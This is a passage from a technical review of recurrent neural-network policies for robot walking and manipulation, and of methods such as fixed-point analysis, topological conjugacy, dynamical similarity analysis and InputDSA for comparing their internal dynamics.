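where τ is the time constant in steps. Sixty fast units had τ = 5 and twenty slow ones had τ = 70. At 150 ms per step, these correspond to about 0.75 and 10.5 seconds. The robot moved a block up and down, left and right, or backwards and forwards, three times each. It also touched the block with one hand and clapped three times. Apart from the clapping, it practised every action with the block in five positions. The starting state of the slow units specified the action.

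While the robot moved the block back and forth, the activity of the fast units traced closed curves on a plot of two principal components. When the block's position changed, the curve shifted but kept its shape. The slow units barely responded to the block's position, and their activity did not repeat with the movement. The shifted curves are geometrically similar to the ANYmal's stacked rings, which moved along an axis as the commanded speed rose.

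The curves have not been shown to be limit cycles. Yamashita and Tani did not disturb the hidden state or measure its stability, and the robot stops after three repetitions, whereas a stable limit cycle would continue indefinitely under constant conditions. The fast units may have a limit cycle that disappears after the third repetition as the slow units drift, or the whole action may be one long transient that follows a similar path three times. Freezing the slow units halfway through would help distinguish these explanations, because the movement would continue indefinitely only under the first.

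The researchers tested whether the fast and slow units served different functions. They retrained only the connections of the slow units, and the robot learned to move the block up and down and then left and right, a sequence it had never performed. The fast units traced nearly the same curves as before, partly because the other connections could not change, but the result shows that the network could reuse its existing movements in a new order. When the slow units were as fast as the fast ones, the network made larger errors on both the original actions and the new sequences.

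Yamashita and Tani trained their standard network five times from different initial weights. Four of the resulting robots succeeded in every test, and the fifth succeeded in 95 per cent. Separately trained networks can therefore reach the same behaviour. The published comparison between runs covers only training error and success, so we don't know whether the other four networks had the same curves as the one plotted, or the same rule of evolution.

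### Simulated arms and the brains of monkeys

Neuroscientists have been drawn to reaching because they can compare a trained network with recordings from an animal making the same movement. In 2015, David Sussillo, Mark Churchland and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reproduce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys. The inputs were simple, so the networks had to generate the complicated timing of the muscle commands themselves. They did so with a low-dimensional oscillation that resembled activity in the monkeys' motor cortex.

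This kind of oscillation could come from a fixed point rather than a limit cycle. Because a reach is short, a state that circles a fixed point once while settling into it would produce the necessary rise and fall in muscle activity, then come to rest as a reach should. The networks generated muscle commands without feedback from an arm, so the result is only indirect evidence about policies that control a limb through feedback.

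The networks resembled the monkeys only when training also favoured simple solutions. Without that pressure, networks could match the muscle activity with different internal dynamics, which is a clear case of solution degeneracy. Part of the agreement between network and monkey therefore came from how the researchers chose to train the networks.

In a 2024 preprint, *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Olivier Codol and colleagues trained recurrent networks to move a biomechanical model of a primate arm. Some networks learned by reinforcement learning and others by supervised learning, which uses the error in the movement directly to correct the weights. They compared both kinds of network with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. The reinforcement-trained networks matched the monkeys better in the geometry and dynamics of their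 activity, and in how they adapted when something disturbed the movement. The match depended on giving the simulated limb realistic mechanical properties.

This suggests that two policies for the same arm can differ internally because of the teaching signal. However, similarity to a monkey is an indirect way to compare two networks, since both could resemble the animal in different respects. The two methods also reward slightly different things and explore different movements, so they may differ in more than the teaching signal. A good match to cortical activity also doesn't establish which fixed points the networks have.

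The study also makes it harder to compare the walking policies with Tani's robots. The ANYmal policies were trained with reinforcement learning, whereas the humanoids learned to predict recorded movements. If their dynamics differ, the training method could be the cause, rather than the difference between legs and hands.

### What a dexterous hand remembers

The best-known recurrent policies for robot hands come from OpenAI. In 2018, its researchers trained an LSTM policy in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation with a five-fingered hand, then ran the policy on a real hand. During training they varied the simulated physics, including the block's size and the friction, so that the policy could cope with a real hand whose exact properties were unknown.

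After five seconds of handling, a classifier given the policy's LSTM state correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average about 80 per cent of the time. The policy had never received the size as an input, so the information in its memory must have come from how the block moved.

This finding concerns the information in the hidden state, and it is compatible with very different dynamics because the classifier separates states without using where each one goes next. It would work if the hidden state settled at one fixed point for a large block and at another for a small one. It would also work if the state followed a loop whose position depended on the block's size, or if it never settled but drifted in a direction that revealed the size.

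In 2019, OpenAI used a similar hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube and intervened more directly on the policy's LSTM. When the researchers wiped the LSTM's memory partway through a simulated run, the policy made its next moves more slowly, then recovered its speed. Changing the simulated physics had a similar effect. The policy evidently relied on what it had learned about its surroundings, but could relearn it. Like other resets, wiping the memory does not identify the attractors.

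Later work with simulated muscles includes a task similar in form to walking. In 2024, Alberto Chiappa, Alexander Mathis and colleagues described a recurrent policy that rotates two balls around each other in the palm of a model human hand with 39 muscles. They found that a few patterns of coordinated joint movement accounted for most of the motion, as in people. But when they removed parts of the control signal, they found that more dimensions mattered than those few patterns suggested.

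Those measurements concern the hand's commands and movements. The constant-input and replay tests would help show whether the policy itself generates the rotation. The hand has an advantage over a legged robot in these tests, because the balls usually just lie in the palm if they stop.

### One body that runs and taps

A single policy that both walks and handles objects helps test whether the two behaviours share dynamics. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and trained it on four tasks. Three consist mainly of locomotion: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting orbs in a maze and escaping from a hilly bowl. In the fourth, the rat must run to an orb, tap it with a forepaw and tap it again 800 ms later (±100 ms). No input indicated the task, so the network had to infer it from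 the images from the rat's head camera.

The network had a "core" LSTM that learned to predict reward, followed by one or more "policy" LSTMs that produced the actions. Activity in the core changed over one to ten seconds and differed between tasks. Activity in the policy layers changed within a second and overlapped more when different tasks called for the same behaviour, such as running. The network thus appears to reuse some movement-related activity across tasks while representing context separately.

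During the two taps, units in both parts became active one after another, so that their peaks covered the whole interval between the taps. Merel and colleagues also looked for rotation in the activity with a method called jPCA. It reduces the activity to a few principal components x and fits the equation

ẋ = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M

to them. The condition on M makes every solution a rotation, and the method finds the planes in which the rotation is fastest. In the policy layers, the fastest plane followed the phase of running, and the second fastest followed the phase of the two-tap sequence.

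This comes closest to a direct comparison of locomotion with a skilled forepaw movement. One network uses rotations at different speeds and in different planes for the two activities. But the condition on M also keeps x at a constant distance from the origin in the fitted model. A stable limit cycle, a decaying spiral and a driven cycle can all yield the same rotation, so jPCA can be used to estimate frequency but not stability.

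Units that become active one after another are enough to produce a rotation. If each unit's activity rises and falls like a cosine and peaks a little later than the previous unit's, the combined activity moves around an ellipse in a plane, whether the sequence repeats, as in running, or happens once, as between two taps. Rotation in both tasks is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The activity between taps may be a transient, and running may depend on feedback through the legs, as it seems to in the ANYmal.

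In two networks trained from different seeds, Merel and colleagues clamped selected units at their average activity between the taps. Clamping units in the policy layers disrupted movements more than clamping units in the core. With 64 units of the final policy layer clamped, the rat could no longer perform a spinning jump that it used to reach the orb. With core units clamped, it could still jump but sometimes missed. The layers had similar roles in both networks, but the networks could still have quite different fixed points or cycles. The designers had also built in some of this division of roles by training the core on reward and the other layers on action.

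The tapping task is also a modest test of manipulation, because the rat touches the orb without grasping it or moving it around. The rat spends much of each trial running to the target, so some overlap with the maze task arises because both involve locomotion.

### Reusable parts inside one network

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that networks trained on a set of short cognitive tasks reused the same dynamical structures for steps that the tasks had in common. These recurring structures, such as attractors or rotations, are called *dynamical motifs*, and each carries out one part of a computation.

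*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes several tasks of this kind. The network receives an angle and must later report either the same angle or the opposite one. In some versions the angle remains visible until the response, and in others it disappears, so the network must remember it. Driscoll and colleagues found that tasks which require memory of an angle use the same ring of attracting states, where each position represents a different angle. When they disabled groups of units that implemented particular motifs, the network failed at the tasks that depended on those motifs.

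The networks of Driscoll and colleagues suit fixed-point analysis unusually well. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that the inputs to the 15 tasks in the set stay constant within each phase and change abruptly between phases. A researcher can therefore find the fixed points for each phase and follow how they change at the next signal. These networks have no body whose movements would change their inputs. A hand rolling a ball has no such periods of constant input, because its sensor readings change at almost every step.

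The result makes it reasonable to look for shared structures in a motor policy. Holding a grip and standing still could use similar fixed points, and a policy that walks and turns objects might use one rhythmic structure for both. But tasks within a single network share structures because they use the same weights, so a structure learned for one task is already available to the next. Separately trained walking and hand policies have no weights in common. If they arrived at the same structure, it would have to be because the tasks, the architecture or the training favoured it.

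No published study appears to apply the same measure of dynamics to a walking policy and a separately trained policy for handling objects. The closest is the virtual rodent study, which applied jPCA to running and tapping within one network. Results from separate robots can't substitute for such a comparison because the methods differ in almost every respect. Rush and colleagues searched for fixed points in the ANYmal policy with sensory input set to zero, Tani and Ito let their network run on its own predictions, and OpenAI decoded the size of a block. If a fixed point appears in one of these studies and a cycle in another, the test conditions could explain it as easily as a difference between walking and manipulation.

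## How can the dynamics of two policies be compared?

One way to compare two policies is *Procrustes analysis* of their recorded hidden states. The experimenter rotates or reflects one set of states until it lies as close as possible to the other, and the remaining gap is the distance. Because this method compares shapes rather than dynamics, the distance can be large between policies with the same dynamics and small between policies with different dynamics.

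### Different shapes with one rule, and one shape with different rules

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit memory task, varying the architecture, squashing function, learning rate and seed. All the networks stored the eight memories at eight attractors arranged like the corners of a cube. When the networks were run on the same 64 input sequences, Procrustes distances grouped them by architecture. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which the paper introduced, put almost every pair at a distance close to zero, and a classifier using DSA distances identified the architecture barely better than chance.

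The reverse case used three small noisy systems that model a choice between two options. The first has two attractors, the second has a line of resting states, and the third has a single attractor at the origin. Ostrow and colleagues adjusted the inputs to the second and third until their average paths were indistinguishable from those of the first. Procrustes analysis of the averages could not separate the systems, but DSA, applied to the individual noisy runs, separated them almost perfectly.

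Noise made the comparison possible because a chance deviation dies out near a single attractor but persists along a line of resting states. Averaging over many runs removes these deviations. The ANYmal's ellipse was such an average, so it shows the path clearly, but comparing the dynamics of two policies requires the individual strides.

### What it means to have the same rule

Let f be the rule that takes one system from each state to the next, and g the rule of the other system. For isolated dynamics, f is the memory update F under a constant input. For the closed loop, f updates the body and the hidden state together. The two systems are *topologically conjugate* if a continuous relabelling of states H, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

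H(f(x)) = g(H(x)) for every state x

Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Mathematicians usually write this condition as h ∘ f = g ∘ h, but writing H instead of h avoids confusion with the hidden state.

If x\* is a fixed point of f, then g(H(x\*)) = H(f(x\*)) = H(x\*), so H(x\*) is a fixed point of g. By the same argument, H maps a path that repeats after k steps to another that repeats after k steps. Conjugate systems therefore have the same number of fixed points and the same number of closed orbits. H also maps attractors to attractors, and saddles to saddles with the same number of unstable directions.

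Because H may bend and stretch the state space, conjugate systems can differ in distances, angles and how fast they recover from a deviation. For example, the rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.8x are conjugate through H(x) = x^0.322 for x ≥ 0, with H(−x) = −H(x). But a deviation falls below a hundredth of its original size in 7 steps under the first rule and 21 under the second, a difference that could determine whether a robot falls over.

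A stricter definition requires H and its inverse to be smooth, which rules out this example because x^0.322 is infinitely steep at zero. Under this definition, the eigenvalues at corresponding fixed points must agree. The table lists the properties two systems must share under each definition, and those they share if they differ only in speed.

| Property | Continuous relabelling | Smooth relabelling | Same paths at a different speed |
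|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of fixed points | Same | Same | Same |
| Which attractors each saddle leads to | Same | Same | Same |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | Can differ | Same | Can differ |
| Period of a cycle | Same | Same | Differs |
| Floquet multipliers | Can differ | Same | Same |
| Distances and angles | Can differ | Can differ | Same |

Two policies with different numbers of hidden components, such as 128 and 256, cannot be conjugate over their whole state spaces, because no continuous, invertible relabelling exists between spaces of different dimension. They can still be conjugate on smaller sets within those spaces, such as the cycles or surfaces on which their activity settles.

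### Comparing feature by feature

With access to the weights, an experimenter can list the features of each policy and try to match them. For fixed points, the experimenter chooses the same constant observation for both policies, runs the search in each, and records the eigenvalues at every point found. The policy's output at a point can suggest which point in the other policy matches it. In the three-bit network, for example, the attractor for "plus, minus, plus" should match the attractor with the same outputs in another network.

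The next step is to compare how the fixed points are connected. Running the network from points slightly to either side of a saddle, along its unstable direction, shows which attractors the saddle leads to. These paths can be drawn as links in a diagram whose nodes are the fixed points. Two networks could each have four attractors and three saddles, but if one diagram is a chain and the other a star, no relabelling of the fixed points would make them match.

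Comparing cycles requires fewer numbers, mainly each cycle's period and its largest Floquet multipliers. The multipliers describe one full cycle, so they do not depend on how long it takes.

If two networks have different numbers of fixed points, those points cannot be matched one to one. Rush and colleagues found three fixed points in one ANYmal policy and seven in another. If they found every fixed point, the isolated dynamics of the two policies are not conjugate under zero sensory input. An experimenter could still match the two attractors in one policy to the two in the other and leave out the remaining points, but this would support a weaker claim.

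The number of fixed points can also change when the dynamics barely do. When the input of the single unit from the section on finding fixed points rises from 0.53 to 0.54, two of its three fixed points disappear, but its next state changes by at most 0.01 from any current state. The state can still linger near where the two fixed points were for about 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 50 steps per second. If the robot's sensor readings change several times a second, the extra fixed points may make no practical difference. A useful comparison therefore needs to measure how far apart two systems are, as well as test whether they are exactly equivalent.

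### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

DSA works from recordings and doesn't require anyone to find a fixed point. It relies on the fact that a nonlinear rule can become linear if we keep track of more quantities. Take the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)²

This is not linear in x and y. But x² is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so x, y and x² together follow a linear rule with a 3×3 matrix. The *Koopman operator* extends this idea to all functions of the state. It is always linear, but it usually needs infinitely many quantities, so DSA approximates it with a finite matrix.

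The extra quantities come from the past. For each time step, the experimenter stacks the current state and several earlier ones into one long vector, a procedure called *delay embedding*. A sine wave shows why this helps. One reading doesn't determine the next, because the wave could be rising or falling, but two readings do:

x(t+1) = 2cos(θ)·x(t) − x(t−1)

where θ is the angle the wave advances per step. Delays can also separate the two passes through the crossing of a figure eight, since the states just before the crossing differ.

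The next step reduces the long vectors to the r combinations that vary most and scales these to equal variance. If v(t) is the reduced vector, least squares gives the matrix A that best predicts the next one:

v(t+1) ≈ A·v(t)

If r is large enough to keep every direction, the scaling cancels the effect of any invertible linear change of the hidden state. For example, stretching one axis tenfold and compensating in the weights does not change the result.

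Each policy now has its own matrix, A₁ or A₂. The distance is

d = min over orthogonal C of ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An orthogonal matrix C rotates or reflects the state space. It appears on both sides because turning the space changes both the states and the directions in which they move. Ostrow and colleagues also use an angular version, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists after alignment. It runs from 0 to π.

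DSA rated a vanilla RNN and a GRU that both produced sine waves at a range of frequencies as highly similar, but only when it included both the delays and the fitted linear rule. In another test, a bump of activity moved around a ring of neurons. Distorting the ring without breaking it kept the angular distance at 0.05 to 0.12. Cutting the ring turned it into a curved line, and the distance between the intact ring and the line was close to π/2. This difference matters for a rhythm because a bump can circle a ring but not a line.

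### Delays, rank and computing time

The number of delays and the rank r affect the result. If either is too low, A misses part of the dynamics, and if the rank is too high, A fits noise. Both policies need the same rank so that their matrices are the same size. Ostrow and colleagues recommend choosing values at which A predicts the recordings well. They used 75 delays and a rank of 100 for the memory networks, and 10 delays and a rank of 1,000 for the distorted ring. At 20 ms per step, 75 delays would cover 1.5 seconds, or three footsteps of a robot that takes two per second.

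*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of rank. Random noise produces components of a predictable size, so the method (fastDSA) sets a threshold from the data and keeps the components above it. If this gives different ranks for two recordings, it uses the larger. In a test on a chaotic system with three variables, embedded in 128 noisy measurements, the threshold gave the correct rank of 3 at moderate noise levels. When there is very little noise, the threshold can drop too low and give too high a rank. This could be a problem for simulated robots, whose recordings may contain no noise. The experimenter still has to choose the delays, either by hand or with a slower statistical search.

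FastDSA also speeds up the search for C. The original procedure keeps C orthogonal at every step, whereas two of the three new solvers let it drift slightly from orthogonality and then correct it. Behrad and colleagues recommend the Landing solver, which was the most reliable on large matrices. They report a speed-up of about 15 times on the ring tests in their results, but give a figure of 150 times or more for the distorted ring in their discussion.

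The original DSA takes 30 seconds to a few minutes to compare one pair on a GPU. This is manageable for ten policies, which make 45 pairs, but the 240 memory networks make 28,680 pairs, which would take about ten days even at 30 seconds each.

No solver is guaranteed to find the best C, so a positive distance may partly reflect a failed search. When Behrad and colleagues tested the solvers on pairs of matrices that an orthogonal C could align exactly, two of the new solvers rarely returned a distance of zero for matrices larger than 2×2. One solver also excludes reflections, which may be needed to match two policies that run around the same hidden-state cycle in opposite directions. That difference in direction could result from the random seed alone.

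### Two strides at different speeds

Suppose two policies make identical strides, one at 1.5 strides per second and the other at 2. An experimenter samples both hidden states every 20 ms. In the simplest case, each state moves steadily around a circle, and the angle per step is

2π × 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.188 radians

2π × 2 × 0.02 = 0.251 radians

Each fitted matrix is then a 2×2 rotation, and the distance between the two matrices under the best alignment is about 0.09. If the experimenter instead takes 25 samples per stride from each policy, both states turn by 0.251 radians per sample, so the distance is zero.

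The distance of 0.09 depends on the rank, so it can't be interpreted alone. A real stride is not a pure sine wave. Also keeping its second harmonic, which repeats twice per stride, makes the matrices 4×4 and raises the distance between the same two gaits to about 0.20.

Stride frequency counts as a difference under conjugacy. The faster gait returns exactly to its starting state after 25 time steps, while the slower one takes 100 time steps, or three strides, so no relabelling of states can match them. The difference also matters in practice. For example, a fixed sensor delay takes up a larger share of a faster stride, and an engineer looking for an internal pattern generator will want to know its frequency.

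But a single policy can change its own frequency. The ANYmal policy's frequency rose by the same half a stride per second between its slowest and fastest commands, so the simple calculation gives a distance of 0.09 between the policy and itself. The result also depends on the unit of time. The Mini Pupper's gaits at its two decision rates differ greatly when measured per second but only slightly when measured per decision.

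Rescaling time can create differences too. Suppose two policies run at 1.5 and 2 strides per second, and the hidden states of both lose 5 per cent of any remaining deviation every 20 ms. After one stride, 18 per cent of the deviation remains in the first policy and 28 per cent in the second. Their recovery rates are equal per second but differ per stride, so no choice of time unit makes the policies agree in both frequency and recovery.

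It is best to report the frequencies separately and give the distance both with and without rescaling. Rescaling should use one constant factor for each policy, because stretching every stride to the same length would erase real variations in timing. Paths can also be compared without regard to speed. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such method, diffeomorphic vector field alignment, which learns a nonlinear relabelling that aligns the motion of two systems.

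### The objection to orthogonal alignment

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that DSA is not a test of conjugacy, because its distance can be positive for conjugate systems and zero for systems that are not conjugate.

They show that conjugate systems can have a positive distance because a relabelling of states determines how every measured quantity changes, and that change is often not orthogonal. Their main test uses the logistic map

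f(x) = kx(1 − x)

on the interval from 0 to 1, with ten values of k from 2 to 4. At the low end, the state settles at a fixed point, and at the high end it is chaotic. For each map they made a conjugate twin through the relabelling H(x) = x + θ sin(πx), where θ controls how strongly H bends the interval. They represented every map by a matrix acting on 25 fixed functions of x.

They then calculated one table of distances among the original maps and another between the originals and the twins. Each twin is conjugate to its original, so a measure that depends only on conjugacy should produce two identical tables. For DSA, the correlation between the tables fell below 0.5 as θ approached 0.3. Expressing the same maps in two different sets of functions also changed the distances, which correlated at 0.67.

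Unlike this setup, ordinary DSA builds its quantities from delays, so Godara and colleagues also ran a test with delays, on a rule that shrinks the distance to a fixed point. Twins made with a wavy relabelling should again have a distance of zero, but the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8. Changing the rank did not remove the problem. Each system's most variable combinations of delays depend on its own coordinates, so the two matrices may describe quantities that don't correspond.

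Their example of the opposite failure comes from chaos theory. One system is an endless row of zeros and ones that shifts one place at each step, together with an extra bit that never changes. The other is the same except that its row has three symbols instead of two. Shifting leaves a row unchanged only if all its symbols are equal, so the first system has four fixed points, the second has six, and the two can't be conjugate. Yet the infinite-dimensional counterpart of an orthogonal alignment matches their Koopman operators exactly.

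For robot policies, the positive distances between conjugate systems are the greater concern. A steady gait is far simpler than a system that endlessly shuffles symbols, and Godara and colleagues acknowledge that matching Koopman eigenvalues can imply conjugacy near some fixed points. But separately trained networks could easily represent the same variable on differently curved scales. For example, a hidden unit in one network might saturate where another network's unit remains nearly linear. This kind of nonlinear relabelling inflated the distances in Godara and colleagues' tests.

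They propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA) instead. The experimenter supplies a family of candidate relabellings. For each candidate, CSA calculates the matrix P that describes how the measured quantities change under it, then scores how nearly P turns one system's fitted matrix into the other's:

‖P A₁ − A₂ P‖ / ‖P‖

The distance is the lowest score in the family. In the logistic-map test, the correlation between the two CSA tables stayed close to 1, and the method recovered the correct θ. In the delay test, the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08.

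However, all of these tests gave CSA a family that contained the true relabelling, so they don't show that it can find a relabelling when the right family is unknown. Nobody knows the right family for two LSTMs with hundreds of hidden components. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks as a flexible choice, but they tested only systems with one variable. If the family is very flexible, the search may be hard to complete. If it is too narrow, CSA will miss a real match. For example, the four logistic maps with k between 2 and 3 are all conjugate to one another, since each approaches a single attractor from alternating sides, but the sine family isn't built to contain the relabellings that connect them.

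### Is there a reply?

Ostrow and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but they had already accepted part of the point. In *Beyond Geometry* they note that anyone interested only in conjugacy could let C be any invertible matrix. In *Generalized DSA*, the notes to their software, Ostrow, Eisen, Kozachkov and Huang recommend comparing only the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices for that purpose. They write that orthogonal alignment "compares transients as well as eigenvalues".

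Two fitted matrices make the difference concrete:

A₁ = [ 0.9, 0 ; 0, 0.5 ] and A₂ = [ 0.9, 1 ; 0, 0.5 ]

A₁ and A₂ both have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, and a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other. Every deviation shrinks from the first step under A₁, while under A₂ a deviation of 1 in the second coordinate grows to about 1.5 before it fades. The orthogonal distance between them is 0.85, nearly ten times the distance between the two strides, but comparing their eigenvalues gives a distance of zero. If the coordinates were the tilt and sway of a robot's body, an engineer would want to know about this temporary growth. In a hidden state, whose scale is arbitrary, the growth is harder to interpret.

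Behrad and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage of fastDSA. They built two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and fastDSA distinguished them more reliably than a comparison of eigenvalues did. But if the nonlinear terms are weak, the two systems may well be conjugate near the origin. Distinguishing them would then be useful for studying transients but would be a false positive in a test for conjugacy.

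Neither alternative fully answers the objection, because allowing any invertible C makes it easier to match systems that are not conjugate, and the systems with two and three symbols also have matching eigenvalues.

### Does DSA pick up differences that matter?

A measure can be useful even if it doesn't test conjugacy exactly. Guilhot and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes analysis and with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among each network's states. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks perform complex tasks by combining reusable parts, and Guilhot and colleagues used this finding to partly predict how the networks in their comparison would be related.

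Some networks learned a combined task directly. Others first practised some or all of its parts, and most of these then had all but their input weights frozen. Networks that had practised every part should resemble the directly trained ones most, followed by those that had practised some parts, and then untrained networks. With 72 networks per training schedule, only DSA gave this order.

DSA was also the only measure for which more similar dynamics went with more similar accuracy. The relationship was weak, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation across 3,456 pairs, and is of limited help in comparing two policies that walk equally well.

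However, DSA did not distinguish between larger and smaller partial overlaps in training. Of the three measures tested on a chaotic system, DSA changed least when the noise level changed, but it was also furthest from zero when the underlying dynamics were identical. The differences between the measures were small.

One exploratory result suggests that every comparison of policies should include untrained networks with the same architecture. When Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to Mamba networks, most trained networks had hidden dynamics much like those of untrained ones. They suggest that learning took place mainly in the layers that read the hidden state. A small distance between two trained Mamba policies might therefore reflect their shared architecture rather than a shared solution.

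### What a distance supports

A small DSA distance means that similar linear rules predict the two sets of recordings, for the chosen delays and rank. The recordings may not contain enough information for a stronger conclusion. For example, the attracting circle from the first section and a plain rotation have a distance of zero if neither is pushed off the circle. The experimenter should therefore record responses to small pushes in several directions and at several phases.

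The distance between two policies is easier to interpret alongside reference distances. Two recordings of the same policy show how much distance noise alone produces, and untrained networks of the same architecture show how much similarity exists without learning. Comparing one policy at two commanded speeds shows how much distance an ordinary change of gait produces. If policies trained from two seeds are about as close as two recordings of one policy, and much closer than untrained networks, it is reasonable to say that training led to similar dynamics in the recorded states. The policies could still differ in fixed points that neither visited.

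Two policies that use the same mechanism can still be a large distance apart if they differ in stride frequency or by a nonlinear relabelling, or if the rank was poorly chosen or the search for C failed. Repeating the comparison after rescaling time, with other ranks and several starting values of C, can rule out some of these causes. Comparing the policies feature by feature gives stronger evidence that they differ. For example, if complete searches under the same constant input find one attractor in one policy and two in the other, their isolated dynamics are not conjugate at that input.

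Two policies can have a distance of zero even if their rhythms come from different sources. A low-rank comparison of undisturbed hidden states would show almost no difference between the clock-driven unit and the unit coupled to a leg. DSA fits a rule to the hidden states alone, without the signals that drive them. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) extends DSA to estimate the effect of those inputs separately.

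## How can policies be compared when their inputs depend on their own actions?

A walking policy's sensor readings repeat because the policy makes the robot walk. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) fits a rule to the hidden states without using those readings, so the rule describes the network and the body together.

The network-and-leg example shows the result. Its hidden unit follows

h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) + 0.4s(t)

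where s is the position of the leg. In steady motion h is close to a sine wave that advances 18° per step, so a fit to h alone gives

h(t+1) = 1.90h(t) − h(t−1)

This rule describes an oscillation that never decays, although the network contains no oscillator. The rule also depends on the leg. If the leg loses 3 per cent of its displacement per step instead of 5, DSA gives a distance of about 0.04 between the network with one leg and the same network with the other.

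### Fitting the input as well

InputDSA, the extension by Huang and colleagues, starts from recordings of both the state x and the input u. The experimenter lifts each into longer vectors, usually with delays as in DSA, and fits

x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t) + B·u(t)

A describes what the network does by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The hidden unit above has A = 0.95 and B = 0.4, whichever leg it drives. If a network contained both equations of the example and received no sensor input, its A would be a 2×2 matrix that produces a rhythm, and its B would be zero.

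The next step combines the two in the *controllability matrix*

K = (B, AB, A²B, …)

Suppose a network at rest receives a single pulse of size 1. Its state is B after one step, AB after two and A²B after three, so K lists the network's response to a pulse over time. For the hidden unit, these values are 0.4, 0.38, 0.361 and so on.

InputDSA then looks for the orthogonal matrix C that brings the responses of the two networks as close together as possible:

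min over orthogonal C of ‖C K₁ − K₂‖²

Because C appears only once here, this is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact formula for the answer, whereas DSA has to search for C. Huang and colleagues report that finding C takes about a millisecond instead of a second. With C fixed, the experimenter can read off two separate distances:

state distance = ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖²

input distance = ‖C B₁ − B₂‖²

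Each policy usually has its own layers between the sensors and the memory, so the signals that reach the memory may be in different coordinates too. InputDSA can allow for this by rotating the inputs as well as the states, though the extra freedom makes a match easier to obtain.

Huang and colleagues state that the combined distance is zero only if an orthogonal transformation turns one linear system into the other. That needs a further condition, as a small case shows:

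A₁ = [ 0.9, 0 ; 0, 0.5 ], A₂ = [ 0.9, 0 ; 0, 0.8 ], with B = (1, 0) for both

The input never reaches the second coordinate, so both systems respond to a pulse in the same way and have the same K, even though deviations in that coordinate fade at different rates in the two systems. Likewise, K would not reveal an internal rhythm unaffected by the sensors. The separate state distance can still detect such a rhythm, so an experimenter looking for pattern generators should not rely on the combined score.

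### When part of the network is missing from the recording

The simplest way to estimate A and B is least squares, a procedure called dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc). It goes wrong for B if the recording leaves out part of the state. Take two units, of which the experimenter records only x:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + z(t)

z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + u(t)

The input reaches x only through z. Writing z in terms of past inputs gives

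x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t−1) + 0.8u(t−2) + 0.64u(t−3) + …

A fit with delayed inputs can therefore put the numbers 1, 0.8 and 0.64 into B, even though they come from the decay of z, which is part of the recurrent dynamics. Two networks that receive input in the same way could then appear to differ in B because their unrecorded units decay at different rates.

*Subspace identification* fixes this by estimating the missing state before the matrices. Huang and colleagues use a version they call SubspaceDMDc, which divides the recording at each moment into past and future. It removes from the future activity whatever the future inputs can explain, then finds the part of the remainder that the past inputs and activity predict. The past can affect the future only through the present state, so this predictable part reveals the state, including the contribution of z. A singular value decomposition reduces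 the predictable part to a chosen number of dimensions. Least squares on the reconstructed states then gives A and B.

An experimenter with a simulated policy can avoid the problem by recording every hidden unit. The problem recurs if the analysis keeps only a few principal components, or only the cell state of an LSTM, because the next cell state also depends on the output state.

Huang and colleagues tested the repair on simulated 20-dimensional systems, observing only two of the dimensions. They drew two versions of A and two of B and combined them into four systems. They ran each system four times for 5,000 time points, with different random inputs and starting states each time. A good state distance should group the 16 recordings by A, and a good input distance should group them by B.

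They used the *silhouette score* to measure how well the recordings grouped by kind. It compares a recording's distance from others of its own kind with its distance from the nearest other kind. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and 0 if recordings are as close to another kind as to their own.

| Method of fitting | Score for state | Score for input |
|---|---|---|
| Delays without inputs, as in DSA | 0.60 | Not available |
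| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| SubspaceDMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one random draw of the systems, but SubspaceDMDc also separated the groups best over 100 draws. Plain DSA did fairly well on the state even though it ignores the input. DMDc failed so badly on the input that it placed two halves of one system's recording about as far apart as recordings of systems with different B.

The test avoided a difficulty that arises with robots, because a random number generator produced every input and the systems' actions could not affect what they received next.

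### Substitutes for the true input

The true input may be unknown, as it is for most brain recordings. Huang and colleagues therefore tested substitutes for it on a network whose actions affect its own input. The network has 64 hidden units and uses four muscles to move a simulated point mass towards a series of random targets. Its 12 inputs cover the state of the limb, vision and its last action.

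They saved the network at 20 stages of training and calculated the distances between the stages, first with the true inputs and then with substitutes such as the actions, the goal, or the limb's position or velocity. The state distances correlated strongly with the originals for every substitute, even random numbers. The input distances depended more on which substitute they used, and actions combined with positions worked well. This result is less surprising because the true inputs already include the last action.

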